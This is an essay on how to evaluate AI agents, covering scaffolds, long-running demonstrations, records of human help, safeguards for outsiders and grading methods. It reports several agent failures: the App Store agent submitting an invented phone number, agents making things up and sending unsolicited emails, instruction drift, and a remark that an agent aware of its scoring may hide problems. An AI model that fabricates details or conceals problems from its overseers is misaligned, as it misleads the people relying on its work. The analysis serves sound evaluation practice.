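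The choice between an adapter and the standard scaffold can change scores greatly and even reverse a ranking. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the standard scaffold. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard scaffold with 81.2%, but ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 97.7%, evidently with an adapter, which puts it slightly behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

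OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues against the standard scaffold. When ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. The model then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

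OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but it already uses these settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so a test without them underestimates the performance its customers get. The comparison with people also supports OpenAI's choice, because human players remember their plans from one move to the next.

ARC Prize wants to compare models through the same interface, and it believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize told OpenAI that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. This concern is reasonable because, if every company could supply its own memory system, the test would compare products as much as models, and a company could keep adjusting its system until the score rose. The standard scaffold also still separates the leading models,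 whose adapter scores are all close to 100%.

A scaffold that is identical for every model can still suit some better than others. One that saves only visible notes favours models that write good notes. The Decoder also describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features available to Claude.

The standard scaffold clearly fails to elicit the best a model can do, but it is fair for the narrower purpose of comparing how models perform with little help from their software.

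ARC Prize now reports results from both scaffolds, which is the right solution as long as people keep the labels. Its results list has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, which shows GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. The July score came from the standard scaffold, on which GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7%. Going from 7.78% to 62.7% in two months is still a remarkable improvement, but it left much more room for further progress than 99.95% suggests.

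The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far the other way, because the 62.7% also came from a harness (another word for scaffold).

### What evaluators can't hold constant

An evaluator who tests agents on live websites can't stop the sites from changing. Copies like those in OSWorld 2.0 solve this problem, but they gradually become less like the real sites. When a test has to use a live site, the evaluator should save the pages the agent saw and record the date. A later run on the changed site is best treated as a new test.

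Developers also withdraw old models, after which nobody outside the company can rerun them. This can affect a benchmark even when the model under test is new. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 serves as both the judge and the simulated user, so if Anthropic withdraws Sonnet 4.6, the test will change for every model. An evaluator can reduce this problem by saving the agents' finished work so that a new judge can regrade it. The evaluator can also use an open-weights model as the judge and keep a copy.

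Answers also tend to appear online. XLANG Lab released its tasks, websites and recordings of agents' attempts. This makes its results much easier to check but, as with the App Store logs, could also help later agents. ARC Prize keeps the games behind its official scores off the internet and requires companies not to retain them. It accepts that some may still leak over time, so it plans a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

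ARC Prize also compares scores on the public and hidden games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, even though ARC Prize considers the public games harder. Practice on the public games could explain this, but the gap is too small to be good evidence of such practice.

### A setup record for one task

Suppose a travel company wants to know how reliably GPT-6.2 Astra handles the quiet-room request. The table shows a record the company could publish. The booking, tools and checks come from ThinkingBox, and the other details are invented.

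| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does the agent add a room request correctly without human help? |
| Task | Quiet-room request, ThinkingBox-Bench v1.0 |
| Model and settings | GPT-6.2 Astra, high reasoning effort, 1 December 2026; exact version name saved in each log |
| Scaffold | ThinkingBox's own agent loop, unmodified; copy of the code and instructions saved with the results |
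| Memory | Private reasoning kept between steps; no summarising of old messages |
| Tools | 28 that read travel records and 10 that change them; no code execution |
| Starting state | Booking BKG-44935348 with no special requests; one open support ticket |
| Simulated user | Claude Sonnet 4.6; gives the booking reference and room preference only when asked |
| Network access | None, apart from the connection to the models |
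| Limits per attempt | 40 steps, 10 minutes and $2 |
| Attempts | 20 complete attempts, each from a fresh copy of the records |
| Infrastructure failures | One server crash; attempt repeated, with both logs kept |
| Stopping rule | The agent ends the conversation or reaches a limit; no reminders to continue |
| Human intervention | None |
| Grader | A program compares all the records with the expected ones; Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks that the reply says the room is subject to availability |
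| Score | Number of passes out of 20, with a limit reached counting as a failure |
| Released material | All 21 logs, the final records and every verdict from the grader |
| Obstacles to an exact rerun | Withdrawal of, or unannounced changes to, either model |

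## Running one long task in the real world

The result of a single long task can't be averaged with others, so it depends heavily on how the evaluator set up and supervised that one run. In early 2026, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, each published a large piece of software that agents had written, and programmers disagreed sharply about what the two projects proved. The best models are now well ahead of the ones used, so the software's defects are a poor guide to what agents can build today, but the same disputes could arise over any demonstration of this kind.

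### Anthropic's C compiler

Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes running 16 agents on Claude Opus 4.6 for two weeks. Each worked in its own container without internet access, and a script started a new session whenever one ended. No agent was in charge. An agent claimed a job by writing a small file to a shared folder, so that the others would choose something else. The agents produced about 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000.

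Carlini left the compiler's code to the agents and spent most of his effort on the tests they used to check it. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added checks that blocked such changes. When the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, the standard open-source compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the files the agents' compiler had handled, so each agent could work on a different bug.

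The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini used. It could build Linux for three kinds of processor, as well as several databases and the game Doom. Carlini also reported that it relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and that he used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, in his demonstration video. He added that the programs it produced were less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off.

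Within hours of the release, a user complained that the compiler couldn't compile "hello world", the tiny program that beginners write first, because it didn't search the right folders for some standard files. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), a blogger's comparison of the two compilers, reports this complaint along with the blogger's own attempt to build Linux. The agents' compiler processed all 2,844 C files in that build without an error, but the files wouldn't link into a working kernel. Carlini had built a working kernel, so the version or the build settings may explain the difference.

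The blogger also compiled SQLite, a widely used database. It gave correct answers but took over two hours to finish a benchmark that took 10 seconds with GCC's unoptimised version. One of the 42 queries took about 98% of the time, so the overall ratio of 737 to 1 is misleading. The other 41 together took roughly ten times as long as with GCC. The blogger blames inefficient code for the slow query too, but that can't plausibly account for a slowdown of 158,000 times. A bug that made SQLite do far more work than necessary is a likelier cause.

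Regehr (2026) discusses how the agents' compiler handled random programs from two compiler-testing tools. It mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from the other. These tools are designed to expose compiler bugs, so ordinary code should fail less often. Even so, the compiler's 99% pass rate on tests the agents had been working to pass poorly predicted its performance on unfamiliar code.

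Lattner (2026) reviewed the project more favourably in *The Claude C Compiler*, drawing on his experience building Clang, a major compiler. He called the project a real milestone because the agents had kept the parts of a large system working together, and he compared the result to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But several design choices seemed to him aimed at passing the tests, and he doubted that the compiler would work well beyond them.

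Kapoor and colleagues trace the disagreement to a failure to say clearly what the project measured. This is only partly fair to Carlini, who said he wanted to find out what models could "just barely" achieve. He had also asked for an optimising compiler with no dependencies that could compile Linux. The agents achieved the most impressive of these goals, compiling Linux, but fell short on the other two. But Carlini didn't specify how reliable or fast the compiler had to be, so critics applied the standards of a commercial product.

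Carlini had given the same project to earlier models, which makes the result better evidence of progress than most demonstrations. Claude Opus 4.5 had built a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real program, whereas the compiler Opus 4.6 built could. Some of that gain may have come from better tests and a better scaffold.

### Cursor's browser

The task of building a web browser is hard to specify because a browser can be useful while supporting only part of the web. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how Cursor's agents tried to build one in January 2026. In an early design, all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for one another. They also avoided the difficult parts. Cursor then divided them into planners,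 which created tasks, and workers, which carried them out. A judge agent decided after each cycle whether to continue. This system ran for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code.

In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview about the browser, Lin said that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, mainly using OpenAI's general GPT-5 models. People could stop a run but not steer the agents during it. Beforehand, people had written the instructions, supplied the official web standards, and set up a way for the agents to compare screenshots of their pages with correct ones. The claim of "no human help" therefore covers the week of the run, not the roughly three weeks of research around it.

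The first outside check came two days after the announcement, when embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors. None of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly either, and Cursor hadn't identified a version that did.

Within days Cursor added instructions for building the browser. Willison (2026), in a note also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed them and got a working window. Google's home page and his own blog were legible but had obvious faults, such as a huge plus sign near the search button. Both checks were probably accurate for the version each person tried. Lin later explained that he let agents save code with small errors because requiring every version to compile would have slowed down thousands of agents. That explains many of the broken versions,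 but a company announcing a browser should still point readers to a working version.

"From scratch" was also too strong. The agents used an existing library for some of the page layout and another for running JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. They also switched JavaScript off while they worked on their own engine. Lin said he had never told them which parts to write themselves.

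Lin wanted to study how large groups of agents cooperate, and never meant the browser to be usable. Most people heard about the project through a post by Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, which said that the browser "kind of works". The post drew over 6 million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Bill Chen, an OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that the length of a task an AI system can complete autonomously and coherently is a very good indicator of its intelligence and generality. This indicator requires the system to complete the task, so a week of activity and a million lines of code are weak evidence without a product that somebody has checked.

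Willison (2026) reports in *4 posts tagged "browser-challenge"* that the critic, embedding-shapes, then spent three days directing a single agent and produced a basic browser in 20,000 lines. The comparison isn't fair, since a person guided that agent throughout and could learn from Cursor's attempt. But it suggests that much of Cursor's million lines may have been unnecessary, and that the size of its team mattered less than the announcement implied.

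Nobody outside Cursor knows what the browser cost. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that it used 3 billion tokens and cost $10,000 to $50,000, while Lin wrote of trillions of tokens. A screenshot in Willison's interview appears to show one machine using over 13 billion tokens in 46 hours of a later run, so Kapoor and colleagues' estimate is probably far too low.

### The App Store test, step by step

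Kapoor and colleagues studied projects like these before planning their App Store test, which is a good model for similar evaluations.

The agent had to make only a simple app, because the task was meant to test the administrative work of publishing it: obtaining the certificates that identify a developer, preparing the store listing, putting a privacy policy online, completing Apple's questionnaires and dealing with reviewers.

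The main success criterion was publication in the App Store, which is easy to verify and which Apple, not the evaluators, decides. The team also counted how often people had to help, and separated help that Apple's rules or the equipment required from help that the agent should not have needed.

The team gave the agent a virtual Mac with full administrative control, an Apple developer account, and email and GitHub accounts. People opened the developer account and approved the final release, because Apple's policy reserves those two steps for them. OpenClaw, the scaffold, has known security risks. The team accepted them because it wanted to find the limit of what agents could do, and it used the virtual machine to contain the risks. A company with ordinary security rules might not be able to repeat the test this way.

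The team then did two dry runs, which exposed several faults in the scaffold. Setting everything up took about eight hours of staff time and $50. The dry runs stopped before submission to avoid adding to Apple's queue, so the team couldn't rehearse the review process, the part it most wanted to study.

The team told the agent about the evaluation and its scoring rule. Trying to hide the test would probably have failed, since models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The researchers also argue that an agent that publishes an app has shown it can publish one, whether or not it knew it was being watched. This argument holds for ability but is weaker for conduct, because an agent that knows the scoring rule may hide a problem instead of asking for help.

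Building and submitting the app took 45 minutes and cost $25. Nearly all the rest of the roughly $1,000 was spent checking for Apple's decision every five minutes for ten days. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, handed the checks to smaller subagents and shortened its memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost about $8,400. An ordinary program that checked the status and woke the agent only when the status changed would have cost almost nothing.

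People helped five times:

| Obstacle | Times | Cause, according to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's login and two-factor prompts | 2 | Apple blocks software from approving them |
| Crash of the scaffold's background program | 1 | Infrastructure |
| Approval before release | 1 | Apple's policy |
| Login details the agent couldn't find | 1 | The agent, which already had them |

A team member answered the last request by suggesting that the agent reuse the details it already had. The agent then found a stored key and resumed checking without logging in. This small suggestion showed that the agent could recover mostly by itself, which pasting in the key would not have shown.

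The count doesn't include the agent's worst mistake, the invented phone number (one reserved for use in fiction), because nobody intervened. The agent filled in the form and submitted the app in only 45 minutes, so the team's daily check was almost certain to come too late. The team found the number only when it later reviewed the logs.

Apple's reviewers missed the false number, the broken sound switch, and visible formatting errors in the listing's screenshot. Publication showed that the agent could get an app through review, as the team had intended, but it was weak evidence that the app was good. Because the reviewers raised no objections, the test did not show how the agent would respond to a rejection.

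### Recording human help

Helping an agent past an obstacle is legitimate if the obstacle has nothing to do with the ability under test. The temptation is to decide this afterwards, when every obstacle can look like bad luck. A better practice is to list the permitted kinds of help before the run starts, and to record four things each time somebody steps in:

1. *When.* Give the time, how long the agent had been stuck, and what it had spent so far.
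2. *Why.* Describe what stopped the agent, and whether it asked for help or a person noticed the problem.
3. *How.* Keep the exact words, files or clicks, including anything the person knew that the agent couldn't have known.
4. *Whether the obstacle belonged to the ability under test.* Give a reason, and ask someone who isn't running the evaluation to classify it independently.

The person helping the agent should start with the smallest hint that might work. In a sandbox, if the budget allows, the evaluator can save a copy of the agent's work before helping and let a second agent continue from it without help. The evaluator should also record when a bad run is stopped and another started. Cursor's staff couldn't steer their agents, but even without steering, a team that can restart a run can choose which one to publish.

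Carlini's test with GCC is a hard case for this method. A record of it might look like this:

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| When? | After the agents had passed most of the test suites and started on Linux; no time or cost published |
| Why? | All 16 agents were stuck on the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes |
| How? | Carlini wrote a test that used GCC for most of the files, so that each agent could work on a different bug |
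| Part of the ability under test? | Disputed |

The obstacle was arguably incidental. The agents got in one another's way because of how Carlini had arranged them, and his test contained none of the compiler's code. But tracking down bugs in a huge program is a large part of building a compiler. An experienced engineer might well have thought of comparing the results with GCC's, and the agents evidently hadn't.

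Whether Carlini's help counts against the result depends on the claim. His help was part of the setup if the claim is that agents can write a compiler when someone gives them excellent tests, but if the claim is that they can build one by themselves, he helped with the task being tested. Kapoor and colleagues' survey lists his role as "monitoring", which understates it. A fair summary would be that agents wrote a compiler that could build Linux after a person devised a way for them to isolate the bugs.

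The scaffold crash in the App Store test is a milder example, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that calling it an infrastructure failure was a judgement. A firm planning to leave the same scaffold running unattended for ten days should count the crash as a failure. When a classification is this uncertain, the evaluator should publish both totals, which in this case are one and two avoidable interventions.

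### What months of running reveal

A run of a few days gives other people little time to discover an agent's weaknesses. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a Claude agent manage a small shop in Anthropic's office. Kapoor and colleagues report that the shop lost money because the agent planned poorly, made up information and gave excessive discounts. In a second phase, with newer models and more locations, the shop made a profit each week, but journalists from the *Wall Street Journal* still talked the agent into giving its stock away. A test with cooperative customers or an average of weekly profits might not have revealed this weakness.

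In AI Village, which has run since April 2025, the organisation AI Digest gives several agents their own computers, a group chat and open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. Over the first year, agents repeatedly made things up and got stuck in unproductive loops, though models from late 2025 did noticeably better. Long projects like these are good at showing which failures persist, but they rarely show what caused an improvement. By the second phase of Project Vend, for instance, the model, the shop and the customers had all changed.

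Long real-world tasks also cost money to keep running. AI Village costs about $50,000 a year, more than twice what the C compiler cost to build.

### The cost to outsiders

An agent in a real setting can impose on people who never agreed to take part. In AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. In the App Store test, Apple's staff reviewed an app that existed only for research, and received a false phone number with it. The team notified Apple only after the review was over.

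Carlini's agents had no internet access, so they could hardly burden anyone outside the experiment. Cutting off access is the surest way to protect outsiders, but it rules out anything like the App Store test.

Less drastic precautions keep more of the real setting:

| Precaution | What it prevents | What it costs in realism |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every message, payment and submission | Most harm to outsiders | The agent no longer works unattended, and the person may correct its mistakes |
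| A second model watches the run and can pause it | Harm that a daily check would find too late | Little, apart from interruptions when it raises a false alarm |
| The agent can reach only listed websites | Actions on unrelated sites | The agent can't use resources that the evaluator didn't foresee |
| The agent has its own accounts, with low spending limits | Large losses and misuse of private data | Some tasks need more access or money |
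| The people on the other side agree beforehand | Wasting the time of unwilling participants | They may treat a known test differently |
| The agent works on copies of real sites | Nearly all contact with outsiders | No real reviewers or customers |

Kapoor and colleagues recommend the second precaution, partly because of the phone number. A monitoring model can also miss things, so a person should first approve any action that can't be undone, such as emailing a stranger.

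Evaluators can require approval for an agent's actions and still learn what it would have done without approval, if they log each proposed action before deciding whether to allow it. In the App Store test, the team could have recorded the invented phone number as a failure, then replaced it with a real one before the submission went to Apple.

That version would not have shown that an app with a false phone number could pass Apple's review. To learn that, an evaluator has to let the false number through, and should first ask permission from someone at Apple who can keep the test secret from the reviewers.

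## Grading open-ended work

Skilled people often disagree about whether a piece of work is good, so the score for an open-ended task depends on the grader as well as the agent. Evaluators mostly use four kinds of grader, and many combine them.

| Grader | What it catches | What it misses | Cost | How to measure agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Work that doesn't run or gives wrong results | Poor quality outside the tests; valid work done in an unexpected way | Very little per run, but a lot to write | How often experts accept work that passes and reject work that fails |
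| Experts comparing work blind | Differences in overall quality, including ones nobody listed beforehand | Whether any of the work is good enough to use | An hour or more of an expert's time per comparison | How often two experts prefer the same work |
| Experts using a rubric | Specific faults | Faults that the rubric leaves out | From minutes to days per piece of work | How often two experts give the same mark on the same criterion |
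| Language models | Many of the faults that experts find | Faults in material they can't open, see or hear | Much less than an expert | How often the model agrees with experts, compared with how often experts agree with each other |

### Automatic tests

Tests are a natural choice when the work either functions or doesn't. But code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the people who have to maintain it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often this happens. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.)

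METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Those projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell them who or what had written the changes. For each change, they decided whether they would merge it or ask for corrections, and gave their main reason.

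Maintainers' decisions are partly a matter of taste, so METR also had them review 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would have an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this correction, merge rates were still 24 percentage points below SWE-bench scores on average. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and others broke something else or didn't fix the bug.

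The correction is sensible but rough. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty. Even at 55%, the average gap would be about 16 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, since those changes were already part of the projects.

The study is better evidence about the tests than about what the agents could do. The tests can't check whether code is easy to maintain, however good the model is. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments, so the study doesn't show that agents couldn't write acceptable code. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the merge rates are out of date.

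Good work can also fail tests. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular fix, so a different valid fix may fail. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid changes for only one problem.

### Experts comparing work blind

One task in OpenAI's GDPval is to draw a stage plan for a touring band. A program could confirm that the plan is a one-page PDF, but could not easily judge whether a sound crew could work from it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) instead used human judges who work in the occupation each task comes from.

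To build the GDPval benchmark, OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector it chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses and audio technicians, and their workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the product that the expert delivered. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation.

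To grade a model, another expert in the occupation looks at the request and the files, then ranks two or more unlabelled products. Each model did every published task three times, and three experts compared each attempt with the human expert's product, for 1,980 comparisons per model.

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader prefers the model's work to the expert's. If a model wins 35 of 100 comparisons, ties 13 and loses 52, its win rate is 35%, but its work is at least as good as the expert's 48% of the time. GDPval's public leaderboard reports both kinds of figure, as Epoch AI notes, and they are easy to confuse. In the original study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

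Graders can take anything into account, including appearance. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files, mainly for formatting faults, raised its win rate by five points. Clients care whether they can read a slide, so this isn't necessarily a flaw in the grading, but a higher win rate may reflect tidier documents rather than better analysis.

The win rate also doesn't show whether the losing work was usable. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing work, they most often called it acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". A company could tolerate many losses where the work was still acceptable but very few where it was bad or catastrophic, yet both kinds lower the win rate equally.

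The comparisons weren't perfectly blind either. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

The main drawback is cost. An expert's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average, worth about $86 at median wages. At that rate, 1,980 comparisons would cost about $170,000 for each model.

Customers have to check the work too. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as an expert, who needs 404 minutes for the average published task. But if an expert reviews GPT-5's work and redoes the whole task whenever the work isn't better than a human's, which was 61% of the time, the average task takes about 4 minutes for the model, 109 for the review and 246 for the repeats. The total is roughly 360 minutes, only 11% less than the expert would need alone.

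Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement by giving each verdict a score: 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with scores H₁ and H₂,

agreement = the average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

Two graders get an agreement score of 1 if they give the same verdict, 0 if they give opposite verdicts, and 0.5 if one picks a winner and the other calls a tie. The experts averaged 71%, only 21 percentage points above the 50% expected from coin tosses. A single expert's preference is therefore weak evidence about a single piece of work, but the overall win rate is much more reliable because it averages many verdicts.

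### Language models as judges

OpenAI also built an automated grader for GDPval, based on GPT-5. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, so the grader's margin over chance was about three-quarters of the experts'.

The grader agreed less well with experts about OpenAI's strongest models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable, for example because the grader had no internet access or had trouble with sounds other than speech. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using human experts for grading.

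GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval, uses AI models instead of human graders. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the process. Each model does the 220 published tasks once, in the same scaffold, with a command line and web access. A judge model then receives the task and two models' work, labelled A and B at random, and picks the better one. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models share the judging, with one judge per comparison. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that an earlier version used only Gemini 3 Pro as the judge.

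The firm converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated d points above another should win a share of their comparisons equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The firm fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 and rates the other models relative to it. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gave these ratings:

| Model | Rating | 95% margin |
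|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1838 | ±23 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 | ±27 |

The formula predicts that Claude Opus 5.5 would beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 82% of comparisons but Kimi K3.1 Pro in only 51%. The margins of error are too wide to show which of the top three models is best.

The ratings don't include human work, so they can't show whether models have surpassed experts. Artificial Analysis could find out by entering the experts' original work in the same comparisons, but it would then need to check that the judges treat human and AI work alike.

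Favouritism by the judges is unlikely to explain much of the ranking. The worry is reasonable, because nine of the top 15 entries are Claude models at various settings and one of the judges is a Claude model. But Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro score almost as well without a judge from their own developers, and no OpenAI model is in the top 15, even though one of the judges is an OpenAI model.

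An evaluator who wants to use a model as a judge should first have two experts grade the same random sample of the work. If the model agrees with each expert about as often as the experts agree with each other, it is probably good enough for estimating average scores. The evaluator should also calculate agreement separately for each family of models being tested, because a high overall agreement rate can hide a bias towards one family.

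### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader applies to the work one at a time. It gives the reader reasons as well as a score and makes two graders' marks easier to compare, but the marks are only as good as the criteria.

The benchmark Harvey LAB-AA has 120 legal tasks, each with 44 to 90 pass-or-fail criteria. When Harvey, the legal AI company behind the tasks, asked human experts to choose between otherwise thorough answers, invented facts were one of the main reasons for their choices. Artificial Analysis has since added a separate check for them to its version of the benchmark. One judge model lists statements that contradict the case documents or have no basis in them, and a second reviews each finding and can reject it. The task scores zero if any serious fabrication remains.

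Long rubrics can also magnify small grading errors. LAB-AA's main score requires a pass on every criterion, and the median task has 55. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of criteria at random, a flawless document would pass all 55 only 58% of the time (0.99⁵⁵). Artificial Analysis averages the verdicts of three judges, but averaging wouldn't remove this loss if all three made such errors. It also publishes the share of criteria passed, which a 1% error rate would barely affect.

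### Shadow evaluations

Research is harder to grade with a checklist, because a paper can meet many requirements and still not answer its question. In August 2026 Kirgis and colleagues reported two "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. This method avoids the problems with blind peer review of AI-written papers, and the agent can't look up the answer.

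Both questions came from papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One was whether researchers can describe and control a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, by adjusting the numbers inside the model. The other was how to detect when a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw scaffold. It had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 of model credits, separate credits for running experiments, and open access to the web. An author of each original paper then filled in a conference review form:

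| Criterion | Personas | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults in rented computers without help. The authors also found their initial ideas reasonable, and similar to their own early approaches. Kirgis and colleagues identify five reasons why the papers were nonetheless poor:

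- **Poor judgment of what counts as good research.** The agents tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, compared this to "proof by example".
- **Uncreative responses to problems.** AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
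- **Failure to back out of dead ends.** The agent working on tabular data rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never started again with a new one.
- **Poor awareness of time and money.** The agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, according to Buntz (2026), in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.
- **Instruction drift.** The agents gradually stopped following explicit rules. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have led the conference to reject them without review.

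The scaffold might have caused the failures, so the team repeated the tabular-data task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a suitable real-world dataset, but its experiments were too small to support its conclusions and it contributed nothing new. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures, though it covered only one of the two questions.

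One objection is that the reviewers weren't blind. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had already answered the questions in their own way, and they were co-authors of the study. There is some sign that this affected David Africa's review of the personas paper. In a side comment that he said he wouldn't put in a real review, he complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", but an agent could do that and still answer the question well.

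Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the problem but say the papers were unambiguously poor. They also published the reviews so other experts could judge for themselves, though they withheld the tabular-data agent's paper and detailed logs because the original study wasn't yet public. The agents' own AI reviewer, which saw only the finished PDF and a review form, never recommended acceptance either. That is weaker support than it seems, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same. An external AI tool did recommend accepting some early drafts.

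The reply is convincing about the main result, because exceeding the page limit and drawing a general conclusion from a few failed attempts are faults no matter who wrote the paper. The precise scores deserve less trust, because each paper had only one review form, so agreement between reviewers can't be measured. A future study could ask an outside expert to review the agent's paper and a human paper on the same question without telling the expert which is which.

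The leading models are also now well ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The two cases are useful evidence of how agents failed in mid-2026, but they can't establish how often today's agents would fail.

### When the answer key is wrong

Even questions with a single correct answer can be hard to grade. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

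Physicists often give their answers as formulas, which they can write in many equivalent ways. The team gave the agents values for the physical quantities and asked for numbers, because using a language model to decide whether two formulas matched would have added another source of error. One problem originally asked for the rate at which axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a material. The team added the axions' speed and the properties of the material, then asked for the rate at two axion masses.

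When the team first graded GPT-6 Astra, several of its answers appeared to be wrong. The specialists then found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these, all the disputed answers were right, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. Each faulty solution would have lowered its score by two percentage points. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a related problem in leading physics benchmarks, where experts who regraded the results found broken evaluations and showed that models were close to saturation.

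Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can only raise a score. This matters less in TheoPhysEval than in a multiple-choice exam, because an agent is very unlikely to reach the same wrong number as a specialist by chance. They could still share a mistake, since some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems. It would be fairer to also recheck a random sample of the answers marked right.

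Chandra and colleagues also found that two of their questions didn't fully specify which conventions to use. They changed the answer key to accept the choices agents had made. Anyone who repeats the test may find that an agent makes another valid choice, and have to change the key again.

### Grading one report

Suppose a bakery chain asks an agent whether to buy electric delivery vans instead of diesel ones. The company keeps each van for six years. Its files show that an electric van costs $12,000 more, chargers would add $3,000 per van, and each van would save $2,400 a year in running costs.

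The agent's two-page report recommends electric vans because they would pay for themselves in five years ($12,000 / $2,400). But the agent left out the cost of the chargers. With chargers included, the payback time is 6.25 years ($15,000 / $2,400), which is longer than the company keeps a van.

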